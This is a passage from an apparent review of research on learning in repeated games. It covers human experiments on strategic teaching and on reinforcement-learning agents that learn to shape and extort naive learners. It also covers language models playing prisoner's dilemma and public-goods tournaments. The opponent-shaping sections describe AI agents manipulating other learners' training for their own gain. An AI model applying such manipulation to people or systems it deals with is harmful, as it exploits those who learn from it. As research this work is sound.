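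Laboratory sessions are also far shorter than the 2,000 steps of Press and Dyson's simulations, so continued resistance after 60 rounds can't show that people would resist for ever. Even after 500 rounds, cooperation with the known program was still far from complete, and we can't tell from the data whether the remaining people were slow learners or had decided never to give in. Wang and colleagues mention both possibilities. They also note that their players couldn't leave the game. People in a market or a job often can, and an extortioner earns nothing from partners it drives away.

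### Strategic teaching

In the experiments so far, one player mostly kept to a policy while the other reacted. A person who understands that an opponent is learning can also choose moves to influence what the opponent learns. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, built a model to measure how many people do this.

The model starts from adaptive players, who use a rule called experience-weighted attraction, or EWA. The rule scores every strategy, gives older experience less weight, and makes players more likely to choose strategies with higher scores. After each round, the strategy the player used gains the payoff it earned, and every other strategy gains a fraction δ of what it would have earned. If δ is 0, the player learns only from its own rewards, as in reinforcement learning. If δ is 1, the payoffs that unused strategies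 would have earned count fully, and the rule comes close to forming beliefs about the opponent's moves and responding to those beliefs.

The remaining players are sophisticated. They know that some people follow the adaptive rule and others are sophisticated too, and they choose the best response to what they expect both groups to do. In the beauty contest, for example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, 70 per cent of the average. Suppose the adaptive players' numbers will average 30. In a large group, a sophisticated player who thinks everyone else is adaptive picks 70 per cent of 30, which is 21. If she thinks half of the group reasons as she does, her number x must satisfy x = 0.7(15 + x/2), which gives about 16. Everyone picks 0 in equilibrium, but a player who picks 0 loses as long as many others are still learning.

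Teaching hardly matters in the beauty contest, because each person has little effect on the average of a large group. It matters in the repeated trust game, where a borrower meets lenders over several rounds and the lenders learn from earlier rounds. The model therefore adds a parameter for how much weight a sophisticated player gives to payoffs in later rounds. A player with a weight of 0 is myopic and responds well to the current forecast without trying to change it.

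Suppose a borrower earns 60 by repaying a loan, 150 by defaulting and 10 when there is no loan, and that lenders keep lending until someone defaults and then stop. Over eight rounds, a myopic borrower defaults at once and earns 220 in total. A far-sighted one repays seven times, defaults in the last round and earns 570. Repaying in round one earns 90 less than defaulting, but it adds 440 to what the borrower can earn later, so any weight on the future above about one fifth makes teaching worthwhile.

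Kreps and colleagues would explain the same behaviour by reputation: lenders suspect that the borrower might be a type that always repays. Lenders in the teaching model can be much simpler, because they only need to respond to experience. Camerer and colleagues found that their general model described and predicted behaviour in both games better than the purely adaptive model did. In the trust game, the version with teaching also predicted behaviour better than a reputation model that allowed for errors.

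A follow-up, *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002), covers 28 sessions of eight-round games with about 25,000 observations. It first used one-shot games to measure how many people are simply honest or aggressive. Most players were sophisticated, and experience made them more so, but the teaching model fitted only modestly better than the equilibrium model. When the researchers asked people what they expected others to do, the answers were very accurate but only weakly related to the beliefs inferred from the teaching model. So people act as if they were teaching, but the model's account of their thinking is less secure. Both models also predict early honesty and late cheating, so it is difficult to decide between them from choices alone.

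### People against programs that learn

A cleaner way to test for teaching is to replace the learner with a known algorithm. Duersch, Kolb and colleagues (2010) did this in *Rage Against the Machines*, where each person competed against a program in a two-firm market. The programs used best response, fictitious play, imitation, reinforcement learning or trial and error, and the participants didn't know which. People often used strategic teaching, and they exploited every kind of algorithm except imitation.

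A small example shows why imitation is different. Suppose the price is 12 minus the two firms' total output, and production costs nothing. In equilibrium each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If the person raises output to 6, the price falls to 2 and the person earns only 12 in that round. A best-responding program then cuts its output to 3, and from then on the person earns 18 and the program 9. The person has given up 4 in one round to gain 2 in every later one, and has reached the Stackelberg value. An imitating program instead raises its output to 6, because the person produced 6 and earned more than it did in the first round. The price then falls to 0, and neither firm earns anything.

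A cruder rule can be harder to exploit than a more sensible one. The best-responding program gives way because it chooses what is best for its own profit, while the imitator responds only to which player did better. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same trait would make an imitator copy defection, so protection against exploitation may also reduce cooperation.

*The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) reports an experiment in which people played against the k-ToM programs described earlier, with different beliefs about what they were playing. The analysis covers 26 participants, who each played 60 rounds of hide and seek against four opponents: a random one that favoured one option 65 per cent of the time, and k-ToM players of depth 0, 1 and 2. The instructions led participants to think that they were playing each other. They also faced the same four kinds of opponent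 in a version where they thought they were choosing between two slot machines. The options and feedback were equivalent in the two versions.

People won slightly more often than they lost in the social version and slightly less often than they lost in the casino version. The difference between the versions was largest against the 1-ToM player and absent against the random opponent, so it probably didn't come from people trying harder in a game with others. In the casino version, people tended to repeat their own last choice and pick whichever option had just won, which made them easy for a learning program to predict. They did this less in the social version. The average effect was small, about 31 correct choices out of 60 instead of 29, in a task that allowed only 1.3 seconds per choice.

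This seems to conflict with the finding by Wang and colleagues that people earned more when they knew they faced a machine. The results differ because the opponents were different. The extortioner's strategy was fixed, so people did better by treating it as part of the environment and learning which choices it rewarded. The k-ToM players adapted to each person's choices, so people did better by thinking about what those players predicted. People appear to use their theory of mind when they believe their opponent has a mind, and whether that helps depends on whether the opponent can learn.

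### Intelligence and learning what others want

Some people may also be better at this than others. Devaine and colleagues found no link between winnings and scores on tests of memory, self-control or empathy, but with 26 people they could easily have missed one. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted people into groups with higher or lower scores on an intelligence test and had the members of each group play repeated games with one another. Over time, the higher-scoring groups cooperated much more in games where a player has to weigh an immediate gain against a later loss, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Sorting people by conscientiousness or agreeableness affected cooperation only temporarily.

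Backward induction would predict the opposite, that better reasoners stop cooperating sooner, only if players knew which round was last. When they don't know, the difficulty is to resist taking 5 points now because doing so will lower their payoffs in later rounds. Sorting shows how well similar people do together, but it provides little evidence about who gains from sophistication when a stronger reasoner meets a weaker one.

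Kimbrough and colleagues tested the more specific ability in their evolutionary model, which is to work out what an opponent wants and use that knowledge in a new game. They had 174 students play 90 rounds with changing partners. Player 1 chose between two branches, and Player 2 then chose between the two outcomes on that branch. Players saw their own payoffs but not their partner's. The outcomes came from a set of seven, which every Player 2 ranked the same way. These outcomes can form 105 different games, but a Player 1 who keeps track of Player 2's preferences only has to learn which outcome Player 2 prefers in each of 21 pairs.

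To keep Player 1 from succeeding by easier means, the researchers removed games in which one branch was better for Player 1 whatever Player 2 did, starting after 15 rounds. After 30 rounds they also removed those in which Player 1 could succeed by picking the branch with the higher average payoff, a rule of thumb that many people had used in trials. The success rate then fell, but rose again over the remaining 60 rounds. The researchers chose not to use a computer as Player 2, because the instructions would have had to explain that it maximised its payoff, which Player 1 was supposed to work out.

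People in the role of player 1 did better when earlier rounds had revealed the relevant preferences, but having met the same game before made no significant difference. This supports the idea that people model what others want. It is weaker evidence against learning by repetition, because there were so many possible games that people had few chances to learn any one of them that way in only 90 rounds. Because the payoffs were hidden, players couldn't tell how their choices affected each other, which left little room for the fairness concerns that made extortion less successful.

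At the end, participants filled in two questionnaires about traits associated with autism, which psychologists link to difficulty in reading other people's minds. Participants in the role of Player 1 who reported fewer such traits learned Player 2's preferences faster, which suggests that the skill in the experiment overlaps with what psychologists call theory of mind. The questionnaires don't diagnose autism, and the researchers knew of no diagnoses among the students. Because partners changed every round, the task didn't test teaching.

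## Experiments with trained reinforcement-learning agents

When both players are programs, researchers can choose how each one learns, stop one from learning while the other continues, and rerun the process from a new random start. The programs in these experiments use reinforcement learning, which means they use the payoffs from earlier play to adjust their strategies and increase later payoffs.

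Most of the experiments use a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other earns 2. Some papers subtract 2 from every payoff, which doesn't change the game, and adding 2 back puts their scores on the same scale.

### Why two naive learners end up defecting

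A naive learner treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment. After each game, it takes a small step in the direction that most increases its score against the opponent's current strategy:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁

Here θ₁ is the set of numbers that defines agent 1's strategy, V₁ is its expected score, ∇₁V₁ is the gradient of that score with respect to θ₁, and δ is the step size.

The threshold from Wolfe and Plotkin, which also applies in this game, helps explain why this leads to defection. Cooperating more raises a learner's payoff only if the opponent's probability of cooperating is higher by more than 1/2 after the learner cooperates than after it defects. If both probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, only one opponent in eight meets this condition. Most learners therefore start by cooperating less, whatever the opponent has just done, and soon neither gives the other a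 reason to cooperate.

Either learner could prevent this by returning cooperation more reliably, because the opponent would then learn to cooperate. But the naive update doesn't account for this benefit because it treats the opponent's strategy as fixed.

### LOLA: anticipating the opponent's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, added this benefit to the update. Their agent, LOLA, assumes that the opponent is about to take one naive step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, and tries to raise its own score after that step. For small steps, that score is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∇₂V₁ as constant in the second term, gives the LOLA update:

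θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

In the extra term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's strategy would alter the opponent's next learning step, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from the altered step. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 gains when the opponent learns to cooperate, which happens when agent 1 cooperates after the opponent cooperates but not after the opponent defects. The extra term therefore tends to push agent 1 towards tit-for-tat.

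Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02 points a round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two types with each other:

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner earns | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| LOLA agent earns | 0.72 | 0.96 |

LOLA earns more than naive learning against both naive learners and LOLA agents, so each player has a reason to switch to it. A naive learner also does much better against LOLA than against another naive learner. An agent that went one level further, modelling its opponent as a LOLA agent, earned only 0.83 against a LOLA agent, which suggested that deeper modelling wouldn't help.

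But LOLA needs to know the opponent's strategy, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues tested a partial solution, inferring the opponent's strategy from its moves, in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they had access to the opponent's strategy, and about 60 per cent when they had to infer it.

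LOLA is also inconsistent when both players use it, since each assumes that the other is naive. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes such agents as "arrogant", because each acts as if the other will adapt to it, which can leave both worse off. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found an extreme case in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses a point to the other. If both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA tends to go straight to make its opponent learn to swerve, and two LOLA agents averaged −86 points a round.

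In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the inconsistency. Assuming that the opponent is a LOLA agent, then an agent that expects a LOLA agent, and so on, gives a sequence of updates that doesn't always converge, so they trained two neural networks to produce updates that each correctly anticipate the other. The resulting agents earned close to the highest total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, although they didn't find tit-for-tat. Willi and colleagues also proved that consistent updates can still fail to keep agents at a stable point of the game, a fault that earlier researchers had attributed to the inconsistency.

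### Planning over many learning steps

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, while Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, plans across a hundred and needs no formula for how the opponent learns. It treats each complete game, together with the opponent's update after it, as one move in a larger game. M-FOS's move is its strategy for the next game, and its reward is the score in that game. Ordinary trial-and-error learning finds a plan that maximizes total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS still receives the opponent's current strategy as input.

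| Opponent | M-FOS earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which never earns less than 0. M-FOS plays something like tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between extortion and outright defection. The learner updates in small steps, so it never fully adapts to one strategy before M-FOS switches to the other. Press and Dyson's extortioner can't push its opponent below the mutual-defection payoff, because its strategy is fixed. M-FOS gains more by switching, like the optimiser that switched from Top to Bottom against a no-regret learner.

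To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues let the opponent see M-FOS's next strategy and take a thousand steps to find its best reply. M-FOS then earned 1.29 and settled on something close to Press and Dyson's fixed extortion, so an opponent that adapts faster loses less but is still extorted.

The result against LOLA is less secure because it depended on the training method. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS by two methods and reported the better result for each opponent. A genetic algorithm produced the exploitation shown in the table, while the other method led to cooperation, with scores of 0.97 for M-FOS and 0.98 for LOLA.

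Cooperation between two M-FOS agents also depended on how they trained. The agents first trained only against naive learners, which Lu and colleagues gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents. The final strategies were close to tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues chose this schedule because independent learning is unstable and its results depend heavily on the starting point, but they didn't explain why practice at exploiting naive learners should lead to cooperation.

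### How extortion can turn into cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation based on a simple version of the repeated game, where they could calculate every gradient exactly. Their naive agents update after every game, while their learning-aware agents update only after a long series of games, so that each update can account for how their play changes a naive opponent.

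A learning-aware agent trained against naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts by always defecting. When Meulemans and colleagues then trained two such extortioners against each other, both became cooperative.

The earlier result that two extortioners defect for good assumes that both strategies stay fixed, so it doesn't contradict this one. Suppose each player cooperates with probability 0.8 after the other cooperates and never after it defects. In this game, that strategy keeps the player's surplus at twice the opponent's. Two of these players earn 0. But if one of them learns, it gains by cooperating more, including after a defection, because it loses 1 point for each extra act of cooperation and gets back 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The same is true of the other player, so if both keep learning, they move away from mutual defection.

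Agents still need a reason to learn extortion. When Meulemans and colleagues trained only learning-aware agents together, all of them kept defecting. In such a group, each agent's strategy is fixed during the series of games from which the others learn, so none can discover that its play influences how the others learn. In a mixed group, naive learners reward extortion, which moves the learning-aware agents away from defection, and they then make one another more cooperative. Unconditional defection by everyone is no longer an equilibrium in the mixed group.

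The same account explains why LOLA succeeds and predicts when it should fail. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the real opponent's strategy. After one or a few simulated steps, that learner still resembles the real opponent, so LOLA responds both to a learner it can shape and to something like another extortioner. After many steps, the resemblance fades and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that pairs of LOLA agents scored poorly when they looked many steps ahead. When the researchers froze an agent that looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it, the agent extorted the learner. The pairs' poor scores therefore came from each agent trying and failing to extort the other.

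To apply this to neural networks, Meulemans and colleagues had to account for how naive agents learn in practice. These agents play a batch of games in parallel and then make one update from all of them. A single move therefore affects the update only slightly, but the update affects every game in the next batch. Their training method, COALA-PG, weights these later effects correctly. M-FOS's rule gives too much weight to the current game, and with the same networks it led the whole group to defect.

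COALA-PG agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. They also did well in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game in which apples grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Each player would rather pick apples while the other cleans, and can temporarily freeze the other. Naive agents paired with COALA-PG agents did most of the cleaning, but still earned more than when paired with agents trained by the rival methods. Two COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less.

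### Agents that adapt within a single game

In these experiments, researchers decided which agents were naive and which were learning-aware. Weis and colleagues asked whether one agent could take both roles. A neural network with memory can change its behaviour during a game as it sees more of the opponent's play, even though its connection weights stay fixed. It can therefore learn quickly within each game, while training adjusts its weights slowly over thousands of games.

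The agents played 100-round games, half against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one player with random probabilities. They weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out from the opponent's moves.

Weis and colleagues trained the agents in two ways. The first, A2C, is a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes moves more likely if they lead to better results than expected. The second, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is inspired by the MUPI framework. A PPI agent has a network that predicts the next moves and payoffs, including its own. Weis and colleagues first trained this network on 200,000 games between random fixed players. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then gives more weight to moves that led to higher simulated payoffs. After 20,000 games played this way, they retrained the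 network on all the games so far, and repeated the cycle 30 times.

With both methods, the agents ended up cooperating with each other, on average over 10 random starts. Weis and colleagues then split the process into stages to find out why.

The researchers first trained an agent against fixed players only. It learned to identify its opponent during the game and shift towards the best reply. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen agent's adaptability by making cooperation look like the best reply while cooperating less itself. Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other.

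| | PPI | A2C |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner's score against the frozen agent | About 0.9 | About 1.25 |
| Two extortioners trained together | Cooperate | Cooperate at first, but some runs return to defection |
| Agents trained in the full mixed pool | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The PPI extortioner took the larger share of the payoffs but earned slightly less than the 1 point a round available from mutual cooperation. This suggests that extortion develops because it earns more than mutual defection, even when it doesn't earn more than cooperation. The A2C results are weaker evidence for the last step, because some pairs that had begun to cooperate went back to defecting.

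Mutual defection returned when the agents were trained only against other learning agents. It also returned when they were told at the start of each game whether they faced a fixed player and, if so, its exact probabilities. An agent with this information can play the best reply from the first round and doesn't need to adapt during the game. Its opponent then has no adaptation to exploit, and so no reason to learn extortion. Lacking this information therefore helped the agents cooperate.

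The effect of removing the fixed players is harder to isolate for PPI than for A2C, because Weis and colleagues also replaced PPI's initial training games with sequences of random moves. The A2C agents had no such initial training, and they also defected without the fixed players.

Information about identity may matter less in other settings. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) studied agents that choose their partners and found that telling them whom they faced made no significant difference to mutual cooperation once they could see enough of the opponent's past moves. This doesn't contradict Weis and colleagues' result, because partner choice lets agents avoid defectors, which gives them another reason to cooperate. But it suggests that cooperation doesn't generally require withholding identities.

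### How far the result extends

Weis and colleagues used small networks, with 128 memory units each. The small size may matter because their game always lasts exactly 100 rounds. Agents that could track the round number would have a reason to defect in round 100, and backward induction could then undo cooperation in earlier rounds too. Weis and colleagues argue that for networks of this size, 100 rounds approximates an endless game well enough. A more capable network might learn to defect near the end, so cooperation may partly depend on the agents' limits, as it did with the short-sighted players in Heller's model.

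The game is also symmetric, and both learning agents use the same method and start on equal terms. Neither can hold out longer than the other, so neither can keep the larger share. The second stage of the experiment removed this balance by freezing one agent's weights, and the agent that kept training became the extortioner. Press and Dyson's theory gives the advantage to the player with the fixed strategy, but freezing an agent's weights doesn't fix its strategy in their sense. The frozen agent still adapts to its opponent in every game, which makes it the learner, and its opponent can spend thousands of games finding the best way to steer it.

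The training pool is also a design choice. Random fixed players behave in many different ways, and most don't reward cooperation enough to make it worthwhile, so an agent trained against them learns to look for the few that do. The experiments compare this pool with having no fixed players, so they don't show which fixed players the pool needs or how many. Companies that train their agents separately would have no reason to create such a pool to promote cooperation, though they might train against varied opponents for other reasons.

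Wolfe and Plotkin's large populations reached cooperation without any learning-aware agents, as long as learning rates varied. In both mechanisms, slow learners reward cooperation and faster learners respond to them. Weis and colleagues' agents learn at both speeds, adapting quickly within a game and slowly through training.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues checked several of these methods in November 2026 before comparing them with their own. They reproduced the published scores for LOLA, and for M-FOS against naive learners. M-FOS agents that they trained on the schedule that starts with naive learners and ends with other M-FOS agents cooperated almost completely in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the Coin Game the same schedule passed their check in only one of three runs.

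Meulemans and colleagues' method had no public code, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. Their version learned to shape naive learners but didn't reproduce cooperation in the mixed group. The rebuilt program may differ from the original in an important way. Still, the last part of the three-step account has no independent confirmation for neural networks. Weis and colleagues' result supports it, but three of their paper's authors also worked on the original paper, and Lee and colleagues didn't test that result.

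Lee and colleagues then ran a tournament with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds, and agents could update their strategies between matches. The entrants included SHAPER, which combines M-FOS's two levels in one network with memory, and DUOS, the team's own agent. The version of LOLA in the tournament had to infer an opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves.

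| Pair | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| SHAPER and naive learner | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| LOLA and naive learner | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Two DUOS agents | 2.93 | 2.93 |

Agents that plan over many updates exploited naive learners far more than LOLA did, and two of them earned well over the 3 points available from mutual cooperation. But M-FOS and SHAPER agents trained only against naive learners earned little when they played each other. Adapting between matches wasn't enough to turn extortion into cooperation. The M-FOS agents that did cooperate had also trained against other M-FOS agents.

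DUOS exploited naive learners and cooperated with copies of itself, as the three-step account would predict. But when Lee and colleagues trained it against its copies, they rewarded it for the pair's average payoff rather than its own, so its cooperation isn't evidence that selfish agents would cooperate.

By the end of its 50 matches against DUOS, the naive learner cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16 per cent. When Lee and colleagues repeated the matches with DUOS's strategy frozen after the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds. So DUOS, like M-FOS, gained by changing its strategy as the learner changed.

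Shaping was less successful in Chicken. Both players got 0 if they collided and 3 if they both swerved. If only one swerved, that player got 1 and the other got 4. M-FOS and SHAPER both made naive learners swerve and scored about 3.9 a round against them, but when they played each other, they collided almost every time. Over the whole tournament, the naive learner averaged 1.53 a round, more than SHAPER's 1.35 or M-FOS's 1.34. It lost to both but avoided most collisions by swerving. How well exploiting simple learners works therefore depends on how many other players are trying to do the same.

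Evidence from more complex games is mixed. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a newer shaping method, as working with more than two agents and with incomplete information. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that method's prisoner's dilemma result in any of six runs, but its public code was written for other games and they had to rebuild this part. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) introduces agents that try to influence what their opponents believe. This can improve play in small, controlled games, but when players have hidden roles, the results depend heavily on how accurately the agents estimate future payoffs. In Lee and colleagues' Coin Game, DUOS learned much like a naive learner and scored lower than both M-FOS and SHAPER. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found in *Opponent Shaping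 in LLM Agents* that exploitation of naive learners carries over to language models.

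## Experiments with language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have learned from a huge amount of text before they play their first game, including text about the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have studied how these models play without further training, and what happens when they keep learning from their payoffs against each other. Without further training, a model's weights stay fixed, so it can adapt to an opponent only through its prompt, the text it reads before each move, which usually lists the earlier rounds.

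### Language models among classic strategies

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports evolutionary tournaments that used the standard payoffs. Most tournaments began with two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. All the players played one another, the higher-scoring types multiplied, and this repeated for five phases. Before each move, a model received the rules, the record of the match and the chance that the match would end after that round. It then wrote a short reason and chose a move.

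With the newer pair of models, that chance made a large difference:

| Chance of ending after each round | gpt-4o-mini cooperates | gemini-2.5-flash cooperates | Copies in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 85% | 3 and 2 |
| 25% | 87% | 77% | 2 and 2 |
| 75% | 96% | 2% | 0 and 16 |

The chance of another round must be at least 50 per cent for cooperation to be a best reply to a partner who punishes defection. In the last tournament it was 25 per cent, so defecting was the better choice, and the Google model defected almost every time.

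The OpenAI model's rule hardly changed between long and short matches. After an opponent exploited it, it cooperated again 16 per cent of the time in the long matches and 17 per cent in the short ones. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as becoming a nearly pure cooperator when matches were short, but it usually opened with cooperation, and most short matches ended before it had anything to retaliate against.

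In a final tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined gpt-4o-mini and gemini-2.5-flash. After being exploited, Claude cooperated again 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for gpt-4o-mini and 9 per cent for Gemini. Each model started with four copies. Claude finished with five, Gemini with six and gpt-4o-mini with three.

A much simpler program did at least as well as the language models in the long matches. It assumes that its opponent uses one of four strategies (tit-for-tat, always-cooperate, always-defect, or cooperating until the first defection), updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule, and plays the best reply to the most likely one. It grew from two copies to seven in the 10 per cent tournament and tied with Gemini in the final tournament.

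Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Because they rounded to whole copies, a type with two copies needs a score about 12 per cent above the average to gain a third. No type gained or lost a copy in the 25 per cent tournament, but this may not indicate a stable balance, since the rounding could hide real differences in score.

### What the models' reasons show

The models wrote nearly 32,000 reasons, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of them. Where the two classifiers agreed, about three quarters of each model's reasons involved modelling the opponent. But one classifier counted a reason as modelling only if it included a guess about the opponent's type, while the other counted any reason that depended on the opponent's past moves. "They defected, so I will defect" meets the looser standard, but involves no more modelling than tit-for-tat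 does. Identifying the opponent as tit-for-tat involves more, but still assumes that the opponent follows a fixed pattern. The classification had no category for attempts to change what an opponent learns, so it can't show whether the models tried strategic teaching.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' written reasons helped produce their moves. As evidence, they report that gpt-4o-mini answered 76 per cent of defections with defection when it modelled the opponent in its written reason, and none when it didn't. The second group contains only about 23 cases. A model that is going to retaliate is also likely to mention what the opponent did, so retaliation and opponent modelling would be correlated even if the written reason had no effect on the move.

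The models' mistakes are better evidence that their written reasoning affects their moves. In the tournament where each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini once miscalculated the expected length of a match as four rounds instead of one and a third, and then cooperated, which it almost never did there. It wrote its reasoning before choosing the move, so the reasoning could have influenced the choice. A direct test would be to edit the written reasoning and check whether the move changes.

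### Predicting a move without using the prediction

A model can also predict its opponent correctly and fail to act on the prediction. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports this for GPT-4 in a ten-round battle of the sexes. In this game, matching choices give 10 points to the player who prefers that option and 7 to the other. GPT-4's opponent alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in half the rounds and it scored 50 points. It would have scored 85 by alternating in step with its opponent.

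When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted correctly from round five onwards. When they then had it predict before every choice, it began to alternate, also from round five. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind tests for language models, likewise measures prediction separately from adapting to a partner. Predicting a partner's moves well doesn't show that a model will play well.

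Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4. With the prediction step, people and GPT-4 coordinated more often in the battle of the sexes, and people scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, the step slightly increased mutual cooperation but didn't significantly change people's scores.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 played an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Each round, a player scored 10 points for defecting against a cooperator, 8 for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the opponent's defection. This looked unforgiving, but it was also the higher-scoring response, since GPT-4 scored 90 points and would have scored 72 if it had kept cooperating. When the researchers told it in advance what the opponent would do, it defected from the start,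 which scores 95.

### Models trained to reason

Two studies from 2025 found that models trained to work through a problem at length before answering contributed less to shared projects than models without this training. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally. The group does best if everyone pays in, but each player does better by keeping its money.

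In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds, and gave each copy 20 tokens per round. Players could join a group whose members reward or punish one another. On average, the models without reasoning training contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B), while OpenAI's reasoning models contributed between 5.4 (o1-mini) and 12.6 (o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting).

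o3-mini, however, contributed more on average as its reasoning setting rose, from 9.3 at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Players at the high setting still earned the least of all, about 37 tokens a round, partly because they punished one another heavily. They would each have earned 40 if everyone had contributed nothing. The high setting had only one run, so this pattern is tentative.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared closely related models. In 100 trials of a single-round prisoner's dilemma, each cooperated this often:

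| Developer and models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 | 96 |

In a single round, the reasoning models that defected chose the option that always earns more. The repeated game is a better test of whether they understood the value of cooperation. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of a public-goods game. They told the models that future interactions were uncertain, but not how many rounds to expect. Groups of GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points and groups of o1 averaged 740.

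In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, as always-defect does against tit-for-tat. But GPT-4o then cut its contributions, and the whole group earned less.

Reasoning models differ from their non-reasoning counterparts in other ways too, so Li and Shirado also varied the number of reasoning steps for GPT-4o alone. Its cooperation in a one-round public-goods game fell from 96 per cent with no added steps to 33 per cent with fifteen. This shows that writing out reasoning can change a model's move. But GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in an example from the paper the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so the content of the steps may have mattered as much as their number.

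### Results from 2026

Later models don't follow a simple pattern of reasoning more and cooperating less. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models against one another and against fixed strategies. The prisoner's dilemma had ten rounds and the standard payoffs, and the models knew its length. Three of them represent the main kinds of behaviour:

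| Model | First round | Last round | Cooperation overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% | 1.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern resembles the best plan against tit-for-tat in this game, which is to cooperate nine times and then defect. Claude Opus 4.6 often gives up the gain from defecting in round ten, and an opponent who knows this can safely exploit it in that round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may just not apply backward induction here.

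A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time and its thinking version 26.5 per cent, a far smaller gap than Li and Shirado found for the previous generation. Cooperation also changed greatly between versions, so results for one version do not reliably predict those for the next. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 6 per cent, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Over the same period, cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent.

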